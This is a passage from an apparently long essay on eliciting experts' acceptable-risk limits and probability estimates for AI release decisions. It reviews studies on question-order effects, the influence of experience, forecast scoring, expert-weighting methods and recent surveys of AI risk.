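The method used first can also affect the answers people give with the next one. In *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, Brazier and Dolan (2005) interviewed 58 staff and students at a medical school in Sheffield and had them value seven health states by standard gamble. One group used a ping-pong search for the first four states and a titration for the last three, and the other group did the reverse. The titration was a printed list that started at a 100% chance of success and went down in steps of five percentage points. Three of the first four states were each paired with a similar state among the last three that differed by one level on one aspect of health.

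| Severity | Early state, ping-pong | Early state, titration | Late near-twin, ping-pong | Late near-twin, titration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.875 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.882 |
| Moderate | 0.647 | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| Severe | 0.482 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.615 |

Titration gave higher values for all the early states, although the difference for the mild one was not significant. The gap disappeared for the late states. Brazier and Dolan suggest that people remembered their earlier answers, which pulled the later titration values down and the later ping-pong values up. Anyone who saw only the late answers would conclude that the two searches agree. Every test that gives one person two methods has this problem, which is a good reason to alternate which method comes first, as Sutphin and colleagues did in the device study.

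The starting point may not explain all of the early gap, because an interviewer ran the ping-pong search with a board and a pie chart, whereas participants filled in the titration form themselves. It also isn't clear which method gives answers closer to the truth. Participants refused all risk 25 times out of 203 with titration and 6 times out of 203 with ping-pong. Titration starts at the safe end and may have anchored them there, but some thought the ping-pong search had encouraged them to gamble, and one complained that it "yo's, yo's you around".

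The effect looks steadier as a ratio. For each of the four early states, the ping-pong group accepted 1.3 to 1.4 times as much risk as the titration group. If the same ratio held for rare catastrophes, which nobody appears to have tested, ping-pong would give a limit of about 1.4% where titration gave 1%. The difference would matter only if the estimated risk of a release was close to the limit.

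### Which scenario comes first

An outcome tends to seem worse after a better one and better after a worse one, which is called a contrast effect. *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states* (Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this distorts time trade-offs, using an online survey of 1,197 people in Spain. The survey used two sets of health states, and each person valued a mild, a middling and a severe state in one of four orders.

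In the first set, the middling state scored 0.649 when it followed the mild one and 0.793 when it followed the severe one. In the second set, the scores were 0.445 and 0.619. The middling state came second in all of these cases, so fatigue can't explain the gap. Order also affected the much simpler judgement of whether a state was worse than death. In the first set, 8.9% of people judged the severe state worse than death when it came first, compared with 19.0% when it came last in descending order.

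Pinto-Prades and colleagues think contrast is only part of the explanation, and that order also matters because people have vague preferences and want to be consistent. Suppose someone could honestly give a mild state any value from 0.50 to 0.60, and a slightly worse state any value from 0.45 to 0.55. If she values the mild state first and says 0.52, she has to keep the worse one below that, which rules out the top of its range. If she starts with the worse state, she has to keep the mild one above her first answer, which can push its value up.

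One comparison suggests that contrast alone doesn't explain the order effect. If it did, the severe state should have scored lowest immediately after the mild one. In the first set, it scored 0.517 in that position but 0.437 when people went from mild to middling to severe, presumably because each answer left less room for the next.

Pinto-Prades and colleagues admit that asking about only three states may have exaggerated the effects, because three answers are easy to remember and compare. But they report the same pattern in *Learning Effects in Time Trade-Off Based Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, which used data from 3,773 Americans who each valued 12 states in random order. Mild states scored higher when they came later, and severe states scored lower.

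A question's position may also matter by itself, because people get tired or bored. *Learning and satisficing* (2015), an analysis of six valuation studies, found that people answered faster as they went on. They may have stopped thinking carefully, or only got used to the task. A British experiment with health questionnaires, *Administration-order effects in head-to-head comparisons of the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L descriptive systems*, separated the effect of position from the effect of what came before. Moving a questionnaire to a later position changed the share of people who reported full health by 2.5 percentage points, while having already filled in a simpler version raised it by 12.8 points. Participants were describing their health, not making trade-offs, but the result suggests that an interviewer should worry more about which questions come before the important one than about how many.

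### Risks first or benefits first

The last thing people read often has the most influence, which is called a recency effect. Bergus and Levin (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, gave 685 people in doctors' waiting rooms a brochure about one of three treatments for narrowed arteries in the neck. Among those who read about aspirin, the low-risk treatment, learning the risks lowered ratings by 10.9 points out of 100 if the risks came after the benefits, but by only 5.2 points if the risks came first. They were also less likely to consent when the risks came last.

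The order made no difference for two high-risk operations, perhaps because a large risk gets people's attention wherever it appears. It is hard to say which result applies to an AI release with a small chance of a disaster, because the probability is similar to the aspirin's but the harm is closer to that of surgery.

The order of information also affects doctors' probability estimates. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, asked 315 family physicians how likely it was that a young woman had a urinary tract infection. Her history and physical examination suggested an infection, but her laboratory results suggested otherwise. All the physicians received the same facts, but those who read the laboratory results last put the probability at 50.9% on average, compared with 59.1% for those who read them first.

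Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found that both more and less experienced physicians gave more weight to information they received later. This happened whether they gave one estimate at the end or a new one after each fact, so asking an expert to update step by step may not help. Early information can also have too much influence. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer studied how physicians interpret new facts to fit the diagnosis they already favour. An analyst therefore can't assume that the latest information always has the most influence and apply a standard correction.

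### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

Philosophers have more practice than other professionals at judging hypothetical moral cases. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing or dropping a person into its path.

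On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they saw it second. The philosophers' answers shifted about as much as everyone else's, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small difference. Those who said they were experts on the problem, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected by the order.

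Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally bad when diverting came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that question order affects ethicists more than other philosophers, but they give no sign that it affects them less.

Participants also chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, which is closer to a release decision. In one problem, one programme would save 200 of 800 people, and the other had a one in four chance of saving them all. When this type of problem came first, 32% of philosophers took the gamble if the description gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% did if it gave the number who would die. A second problem used the opposite wording, and people's answers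 to it shifted towards their answers to the first. Again, expertise did not reduce the effect.

The order of the cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed the general principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. About 60% endorsed it in either order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found an effect in an earlier experiment but could not reproduce it. Principles may therefore be less sensitive to order than judgements about cases, but the evidence is mixed.

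*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, says later work has confirmed the order effects in philosophers. AI experts might be less susceptible, but the results for doctors and philosophers give a company little reason to rely on that.

### An invented release decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A company estimates a 3.5% chance that its coding assistant will lead to the hospital attack, and will release the assistant if at least three of five experts would accept that risk. The interviewer first asks the experts about either the milder attack, which only cancels appointments, or an attack on a power grid that kills 30,000 people, and then asks about the hospital attack.

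Suppose that the hospital attack seems 25% worse to each expert after the milder attack, and 20% less bad after the grid attack. Its apparent severity is then about 1.6 times as high in one order as in the other. This is a realistic difference, since the loss of health from the middling states in the Spanish survey was 1.5 to 1.7 times as large after the mild state as after the severe one. Applying the break-even formula gives these limits:

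| Expert | Hospital attack first | After the milder attack | After the grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| B | 2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| C | 4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| D | 5% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| E | 10% | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| Experts who accept 3.5% | C, D and E | D and E | C, D and E |

The panel votes three to two against release if the milder attack comes first, and three to two in favour if the grid attack comes first, because expert C alone changes sides. If the company chose the order at random for each expert, the order C happened to get would decide the release.

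### What the remedies can do

The usual remedy is to randomise the order of the questions. In a large panel, about half the experts would see the hospital attack after something milder and half after something worse, so the two biases would roughly cancel in the average. But each expert's answer would still be biased, and in a panel of five or ten the biases can't be relied on to cancel.

Even in a large sample, randomising the order doesn't help with the most extreme scenarios. The worst scenario in a set can only follow better ones, so contrast always pushes its value down. In the first Spanish set, the severe state scored 0.59 when it came first but averaged 0.53 across the four orders, while the mild state scored 0.81 when it came first and averaged 0.87. If a survey about AI includes human extinction, that will nearly always be the worst harm on the list, so shuffling the list would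 tend to make the experts' limits for extinction stricter than if it had come first.

When the release depends mainly on one harm, asking every expert about that harm first is a better option. When several harms matter, the analyst can limit the comparison to each expert's first answer, but with ten experts and five harms this leaves only two answers per harm.

Warm-up tasks have not prevented order effects. The Spanish participants answered an example question before the survey, and the Sheffield participants ranked and rated all the health states before their first gamble. Neither study had a group without a warm-up, so the effects might have been larger without one. Any percentage in a warm-up example could become an anchor, so an example about an unrelated decision seems safest.

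Searching from both ends should reduce anchoring, but an ordinary ping-pong search is lopsided when the limit is small. A limit of 1% is one percentage point from the bottom of the scale and 99 from the top. The interviewer could instead run two searches, one going up from 0.01% and the other coming down from 100%, changing the risk by a fixed factor at each step. If the expert stops at 0.5% on the way up and 2% on the way down, the interviewer should report the limit as a range from 0.5% to 2%. An estimated risk of 0.1% would be acceptable by either search, and only an estimate inside the range would need further discussion.

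Showing experts their inconsistencies is hard to do well. The Spanish survey made people resolve contradictions among their choices about a single health state, but the order of the states still affected their answers. The wish to be consistent across states was probably part of the cause. An expert who gives a careless first answer and then adjusts the others to fit it will look coherent. The interviewer should therefore show the expert all her answers side by side and invite her to change any of them, including the first.

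More time to think might reduce order effects, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of their participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects did not shrink. Fifteen seconds is very short compared with an hour-long interview, though, and Brazier and Dolan recommend longer interviews with time for deliberation. A company could check whether deliberation helps by repeating the interview a few weeks later with the order reversed. If the limits an expert gives in the two interviews fall on opposite sides of the estimated risk, the company shouldn't count her as a vote for either decision.

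## How experience changes the answers

If an expert's limit changes in a second interview, the cause may be her practice with the questions or something that has happened at work since the first, rather than the order of the questions. Unlike question order, experience can teach her something. The security engineer who accepted a 4% chance of a hospital attack might give a better-informed answer after helping a hospital recover from one, or she might only be shaken by it.

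### Practice with the questions

Time trade-off answers become more extreme as people work through a survey, mainly for states worse than death. In the American data used in *Learning Effects in Time Trade-Off Based Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, the average value rose by 0.02 from the first question to the last for states that people considered better than death, and fell by 0.21 for those they considered worse. The overall mean was fairly stable, but an earlier conference report on the same survey, *Learning Effects in EQ-5D Time Trade-Off Valuations* (Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues, 2010), reported a fall of 0.113, so it isn't clear whether practice also shifts the average.

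People may have learned to use the bottom of the scale, or they may have become careless. They took as many steps to reach their last answers as their first, so they don't seem to have cut the search short. Either way, Augestad and colleagues point out that the survey would have produced different values if each person had answered a different number of questions. An interviewer who asks one expert about three harms and another about twelve therefore can't safely compare their answers about the worst harm.

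### Having lived through the outcome

In most health surveys, people imagine an illness, but in an experience-based valuation they value their own current health, as in *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* (Burström, Sun and colleagues, 2013).

It is hard to say which way experience moves the answers. In the averages that Morimoto and Fukui compiled, angina patients rated their condition higher than healthy volunteers rated moderate angina, but gave it a lower value in gambles. If the patients had milder angina than the volunteers imagined, their average should have been higher in both comparisons. But the averages may come from different sets of patients, so they can't settle the question.

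People who have lived with an illness still value it differently depending on how the interviewer asks. Hao, Heintz and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations*, interviewed adults with type 2 diabetes in Nanjing. Half of them said directly how many healthy years would be as good as ten years in their current health, and the other half chose between pairs of lives until they were indifferent. The average values were 0.87 and 0.70, so the first group would give up 1.3 of the ten years to be healthy and the second 3.0. Some patients disliked the suggestion that they "give up" time, so the researchers reworded the direct question for 33 more patients. Among them the average was 0.74, which no longer differed significantly from the result of the paired choices.

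In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) compared imagined and experienced outcomes in a setting closer to software releases. They used standard gambles to value a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested text styles. The 18 possible outcomes differed in how much help the user needed, how many icons the toolbar showed and how good its suggestions were. Thirteen people looked at screenshots and imagined using each version. Another eight tried both options before each choice, doing ten tasks with one fixed toolbar and ten with a mixture of the best and worst toolbars. If the gamble gave an 80% chance of the best toolbar, they used it in eight of the ten mixed tasks.

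People who had used the toolbars tended to value them more highly, and the two groups' average values differed significantly overall. But that test is fragile with only 21 people and 18 outcomes. Only one outcome's average value differed significantly on its own, about as many as chance would produce. Hui and Boutilier believe the experienced values are closer to people's true preferences, but concede that their experiment can't show this.

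The hands-on interviews took two hours instead of 30 minutes, so Hui and Boutilier also tried two shortcuts. Nine people answered the imagined questions after a short training session. Their values were generally lower than those of people with no training, perhaps because the session had shown them how tedious the toolbar was to search but not how much effort it would save over many tasks. Eight others had the training and then answered five hands-on questions before the imagined ones. Their interviews took an hour, and their values were closer to those of the full hands-on group. These groups were tiny too, but the results suggest a little experience can be worse than none if it covers only one side of the trade-off.

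A demonstration of an AI system would have the opposite problem. An hour with the coding assistant would show the engineer how useful it is but teach them nothing about the attack. The interviewer could balance the demonstration with an account from staff who kept a hospital running while its computers were down. However, the staff could describe only what survivors experienced, and no one has any experience of human extinction to draw on when valuing it.

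### Professional exposure

Doctors and nurses repeatedly see illness and treatment happen to other people. Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, asked cancer patients, clinicians and members of the public in England when chemotherapy would be worth having. Patients were much more likely than people without cancer to accept harsh treatment for a minimal chance of benefit. *Attitudes about chemotherapy for Japanese patients with or without cancer* reports a repeat of the survey in Japan, with these shares of each group accepting intensive chemotherapy:

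| Group | For a 1% chance of cure | For three more months of life | For 1% relief of symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 cancer patients | 62% | 55% | 52% |
| 51 patients without cancer | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| 213 doctors | 27% | 32% | 4% |
| 265 controls | 23% | 24% | 15% |
| 397 nurses | 11% | 12% | 5% |

When treatment offered a chance of cure, the doctors answered much like the controls, so being ill seems to matter more than knowing about the treatment. The doctors' knowledge may have affected their answers in the last column, where few of them would take a drug with severe side effects to relieve symptoms slightly. Nurses also see chemotherapy up close, yet they were less than half as likely as doctors to accept it for a chance of cure, so different kinds of clinical experience have different effects.

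*Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) found a similar gap between 63 physicians and 61 patients asked about blood thinners. If warfarin prevented eight strokes per 100 people over two years, the physicians would accept an average of 10.3 extra severe bleeds and the patients 17.4. If we ignore the drug's inconvenience and cost, the physicians treated a bleed as about 0.78 times as bad as a stroke, and the patients as about 0.46 times. The real gap is probably larger, because 57% of the patients accepted 22 extra bleeds, the highest number the study asked about.

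Professional exposure may not be why the physicians accepted fewer bleeds than the patients. The physicians said what they would recommend, while the patients said what they would take, and a doctor may feel more responsible for a bleed her prescription caused than for a stroke she failed to prevent. Among the physicians, those who saw more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeds, which brought them closer to the patients. Perhaps they had seen more strokes, or doctors who are comfortable with warfarin take on more of these patients.

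Devereaux and colleagues excluded patients who had already taken warfarin because people who have made a decision tend to interpret later information in a way that justifies it. In an earlier study, patients already taking warfarin would accept it for a smaller reduction in strokes than patients who were not taking it. Someone who approved a company's last three AI releases may likewise accept the risk of the fourth because a strict limit would imply that she had been wrong before.

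Professional concerns can also directly affect experts' answers, as when Pathfinder's pathologist first gave values unlike a typical patient's. An AI company's safety staff spend their days on possible attacks, while its product staff hear from satisfied users, so we should expect their limits to differ. Some of that difference will predate their jobs, since people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to choose safety work.

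### Learning a risk from a track record

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues distinguish between learning about a risk from a description, as a patient does by reading the chance of each side effect in a leaflet, and learning about it from experience, as a pedestrian does from her own past crossings of a busy street. The distinction matters most when the harm is rare. People who read a stated probability tend to give rare events too much weight, whereas people who learn from experience tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are.

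In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. The two options have the same average loss. At first people tend to prefer the certain loss, but after a few rounds with feedback they switch to the gamble, where they usually lose nothing.

One explanation for why people underweight rare events is that small samples often miss them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this view to Fox and Hadar but argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. If Barron and Ursino are right, people give rare events too little weight even when their sample represents the risk fairly.

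Sampling error alone would be serious for AI. Suppose each release of an AI system has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious attack. The chance that 50 releases in a row cause no trouble is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A company would see no attacks about 61% of the time. It would need about 300 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If ten experts each watched a different set of 50 releases, on average six would see no attack, three would see exactly one, and one would see more. An expert who saw one attack would observe a rate of 2%, twice the true risk. The average observed rate would be about right over many such panels, but most experts would think releases safer than they are because they had seen no attack. If all ten worked at the same company and watched the same releases, probably none of them would see an attack.

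A clean record is still some evidence that the risk is low. If an expert initially thinks the risk per release is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, her average estimate is 0.55%. After 50 trouble-free releases, she should lower it to 0.45%. She should lower it less if the next model is more capable than the previous 50, because their record is weaker evidence about its risk.

An expert who has watched 50 releases go well may hear "1%" in a standard gamble, think "practically never", and accept too much risk. The correction for probability weighting would then raise her risk limit further.

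### After a bad event

People may react strongly when the rare event happens. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used Ontario health records to study doctors who had a patient bleed severely while taking warfarin. It compared each doctor's last other patient with atrial fibrillation to leave hospital in the 90 days before the bleed with the first to leave in a given period afterwards. It did the same for doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin.

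The table gives the later patient's odds of receiving warfarin relative to the earlier patient's, after adjusting for differences between the patients. Figures below 1 mean doctors prescribed it less often to the later patient, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Days since the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 (0.62–1.00) | 0.95 (0.75–1.19) |
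| 91–180 | 0.60 (0.46–0.79) | 1.05 (0.82–1.34) |
| 181–270 | 0.61 (0.46–0.81) | 1.22 (0.96–1.55) |
| 271–360 | 0.72 (0.54–0.97) | 1.23 (0.96–1.58) |

At its strongest, the effect of a bleed was equivalent to the share of patients receiving warfarin falling from 48% to about 36%. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke, which means that many of them probably missed out on a useful drug. The same doctors' prescriptions of ACE inhibitors, another type of heart drug, did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the doctors had become more cautious about drugs in general.

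Choudhry and colleagues suggest two explanations. A dramatic bleed is easy to remember, which makes bleeding seem more likely, and doctors may regret harm they caused more than harm they failed to prevent. The second explanation would explain why a stroke in a patient not taking warfarin had no significant effect on prescribing. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate reaction to strokes, and the figures for the later periods lean toward more prescribing. The evidence that doctors react to bleeds is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore strokes.

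The asymmetry could be greater for AI releases, because a doctor hears about some of the strokes, but a developer may never learn what good a withheld model would have done.

### Telling bias from learning

A changed answer is more likely to reflect learning if the expert can say what she found out, and if the size of the change fits the evidence. Trials suggest that about 5 in 100 patients on warfarin have a severe bleed within two years. If a doctor gives those trials the weight of 1,000 patients, of whom 50 bled, seeing one more patient bleed should raise her estimate from 5% to 5.1%. This might change a few borderline decisions, but it can't justify withholding the drug from a quarter of the patients who would otherwise have received it.

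The first attack caused by an AI system would be much more informative, because there are no trials to weigh against it. If the 51st release causes an attack, the expert who had lowered her estimate to 0.45% after 50 safe releases should raise it to about 0.88%. Nearly doubling an estimate after one event would look like an overreaction in the doctor's case, but here it follows from the same arithmetic.

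But that change should affect the estimated probability, not her maximum acceptable risk. Suppose the security engineer lowers her limit for the hospital attack from 4% to 2% after a real attack. This implies that such an attack now seems about twice as bad to her, and the interviewer should ask why. If she has seen that hospitals take months, not days, to recover, the new limit may well be better than the old one. If she has learned that such attacks are easier than she thought, the company should raise its estimate of p and leave her limit at 4%, because lowering the limit too would count the same evidence twice.

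Sometimes an expert can't explain why her risk limit changed. She may have learned something real that she can't put into words, such as what it is like to tell a family that a preventable failure killed someone. An interviewer can't prove that the change reflects bias, and dismissing it would favour people whose experience is easy to describe. It seems fairer to record both the old and new limits and see whether the new one lasts.

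### Choosing and questioning a panel

A company should choose panel members with different kinds of experience. For the coding assistant, the panel might include security engineers who have handled attacks, programmers who would use the assistant, and hospital staff. The company should report each group's limits separately before averaging them, so that readers can see any split between engineers and programmers.

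Before asking for a limit, the interviewer should also record each expert's experience, including how many releases she has worked on, what incidents she has seen and how recently, and whether she approved any releases herself. Ten experts are too few for the company to estimate the effect of each detail, but it can notice, for example, that the three strictest answers came from people who had worked on the same incident.

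Every expert should see the same base rates, including how many earlier releases caused no trouble and what that record can't rule out. If there were no attacks in 50 releases, for example, the interviewer should explain that this would happen more often than not even if each release carried a 1% risk of an attack. Where possible, the briefing should also estimate the harm from withholding similar systems, since the experts are less likely to have seen any. These figures help experts understand the task and notice when their own experience is unusual, but the gamble itself should still specify the probability.

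Repeated sessions can show whether an answer was a passing reaction, provided that the number of questions stays the same. The doctors were still prescribing less warfarin nine to twelve months after a bleed, so waiting a few weeks after an incident is unlikely to be long enough for its effect on answers to fade. It would be better to interview the panel on a regular schedule, starting before anything has gone wrong, so that the company has earlier answers to compare with those its experts give after an incident.

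## Checking experts' probabilities and combining their judgements

The security engineer can't apply her 4% limit until someone estimates how likely the coding assistant is to cause the hospital attack. If the company estimates 3.5% and the true figure is 7%, she will approve a release that she would have refused if she had known the true figure. Unlike her limit, an estimate can turn out to be wrong, so a company has more ways to test experts on probabilities than on trade-offs.

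### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (r − x)², where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. An expert who says 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Statisticians call this rule proper, because an expert who wants a good score should report what she believes. If she really believes the probability is b, her expected score is

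b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

She controls only the first term, which is zero when r equals b. If the score were instead the absolute difference between r and x, someone who believed 20% would expect her best score from saying 0%, so the rule would reward experts for rounding small risks down to zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, so an expert who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

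Neither rule helps much with rare harms. If each release really has a 1% chance of causing an attack, 50 releases will probably pass without one, and an expert who said 0.1% will then score better under both rules than one who said 1%. To find out which expert to trust, the company needs to ask them questions whose answers it will learn sooner.

### Test questions and Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Method gives more influence to experts who do better on seed questions. The analyst writes these questions about facts that she knows and the experts don't. For the hospital attack, she might ask what share of last year's ransomware attacks on hospitals blocked access to patient records for more than a week. Williams, Wilson and Wilson describe the method in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

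For each seed question, the expert gives a median and two quartiles, which divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, about a quarter of the true answers should fall in each range. The analyst measures the mismatch with

2q Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ),

where q is the number of questions, sⱼ is the share of true answers that fell in range j, and pⱼ is the share that should have (here 1/4). The expert's calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. Analysts approximate it with a chi-squared distribution, which has three degrees of freedom when there are four ranges.

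If a slightly underconfident expert's four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers to ten seed questions, her mismatch is 3.9 and C is 0.28. If an overconfident expert's ranges contain 5, 0, 0 and 5, so that every answer lies below her lower quartile or above her upper quartile, the mismatch is 13.9 and C is 0.003.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also has an information score, I, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score, C, multiplied by I, and experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice the underconfident expert's, the overconfident expert would get only 2% of the weight and the underconfident expert 98%.

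The group's answer is usually the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Another option is a weighted geometric mean, and the choice can matter a lot when probabilities are small. If two equally weighted experts say 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is 5.05%. The geometric mean, which for a yes-or-no event averages the logarithms of the odds, gives 1.04%. It also lets one expert overrule everyone else, because a single answer of 0% makes the group's answer 0%.

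Ten seed questions are probably too few to rank experts reliably. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. And someone who knows a lot about past ransomware attacks may still be bad at judging what a new model will make possible.

### Discussion instead of weights

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) uses a structured meeting. The experts practise on a toy problem, declare their interests and list the evidence they are using. Each then privately gives a minimum, maximum, median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves to the group, and the experts explain their differences. The facilitator then asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if their own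 views still differ. Finally, the facilitator tells the experts what their joint curve implies so that they can revise it.

In a Delphi study, experts submit estimates and reasons without having to meet. They then see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful expert to dominate, but the experts can't question each other as freely as in a meeting.

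Williams and colleagues compared Cooke's method with SHELF while planning a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Three consultants answered ten seed questions alone, then discussed the same questions in a SHELF meeting. To test Cooke's method fairly, the researchers scored it on each question using weights calculated from the other nine.

| | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
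|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Cooke's method | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |

SHELF did best on two measures and Cooke's method on the third. (The paper calls the last column a Brier score, but it measures how far the median was from the truth, not the accuracy of a probability.) However, SHELF had an advantage, because the experts had already thought about every question once before the meeting, and a facilitator was there to explain anything they had misunderstood. With only three experts and ten questions, the result is a weak reason to prefer SHELF. It is a somewhat better reason to combine experts instead of picking one, since nobody would have known in advance to pick Expert 3.

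The weights depended heavily on a few questions. Cooke's method excluded Expert 1 and gave the other two experts weights of 0.52 and 0.48. But Expert 1 did badly mainly on four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45. Seed questions about AI risk should therefore use the same units as the target question, or they may test whether experts are comfortable with a format.

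No method of combining answers removes errors that the experts share. Williams and colleagues cite a review by Wilson in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of at least 0.67 between experts' errors. At a correlation of 0.67, the average of ten experts has a typical error 84% as large as one expert's, and adding a thousand more would only reduce it to 82%. Experts who have read the same papers and worked at the same few companies could easily have errors this correlated.

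### What AI experts have estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

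They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards for AI, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
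| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached 10%. Even with mitigations, none was below 5%.

These figures would be hard to compare with anyone's maximum acceptable risk. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, and few people would accept the same risk of all three. The scenarios also don't specify which safeguards are in place, so the experts whose estimates produced the ten-point fall for dangerous capabilities may each have assumed different policies. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities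 than people with good forecasting records do, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

The study did not weigh benefits, and nobody asked the panel what risk it would accept in exchange for them. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, but that limit comes from outside the study.

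The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate). In one question, respondents estimated the probability that by the end of 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

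Experts also estimated the probability of a much more severe outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid.

The two panels seem to disagree by more than their definitions can explain. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 25% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying this by the median 62% chance that it ever happens gives about 16% for an event with only 50 deaths, though multiplying medians is a rough method. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the gap may be due to the Delphi study's inclusion of harms such as democratic collapse, and to its use of averages, which a few very worried experts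 can pull upwards. Even so, a company could reach a different decision depending on which panel it relied on.

The Forecasting Research Institute left the benefits of AI to its next survey. Forecasts of those benefits would inform the decision about how much risk to accept, but people would still have to make it.

Few of these forecasts can be scored soon. Even the predictions of cybercrime losses for 2026, $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, depend on how AI develops up to 2030. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already public. A forecaster could therefore correctly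 expect governments to intervene early and get no credit.

The institute has also asked its panellists to predict what the panel will later say. According to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded one such result after criticism. The experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress best matched the rapid scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. Someone certain of slow progress could still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

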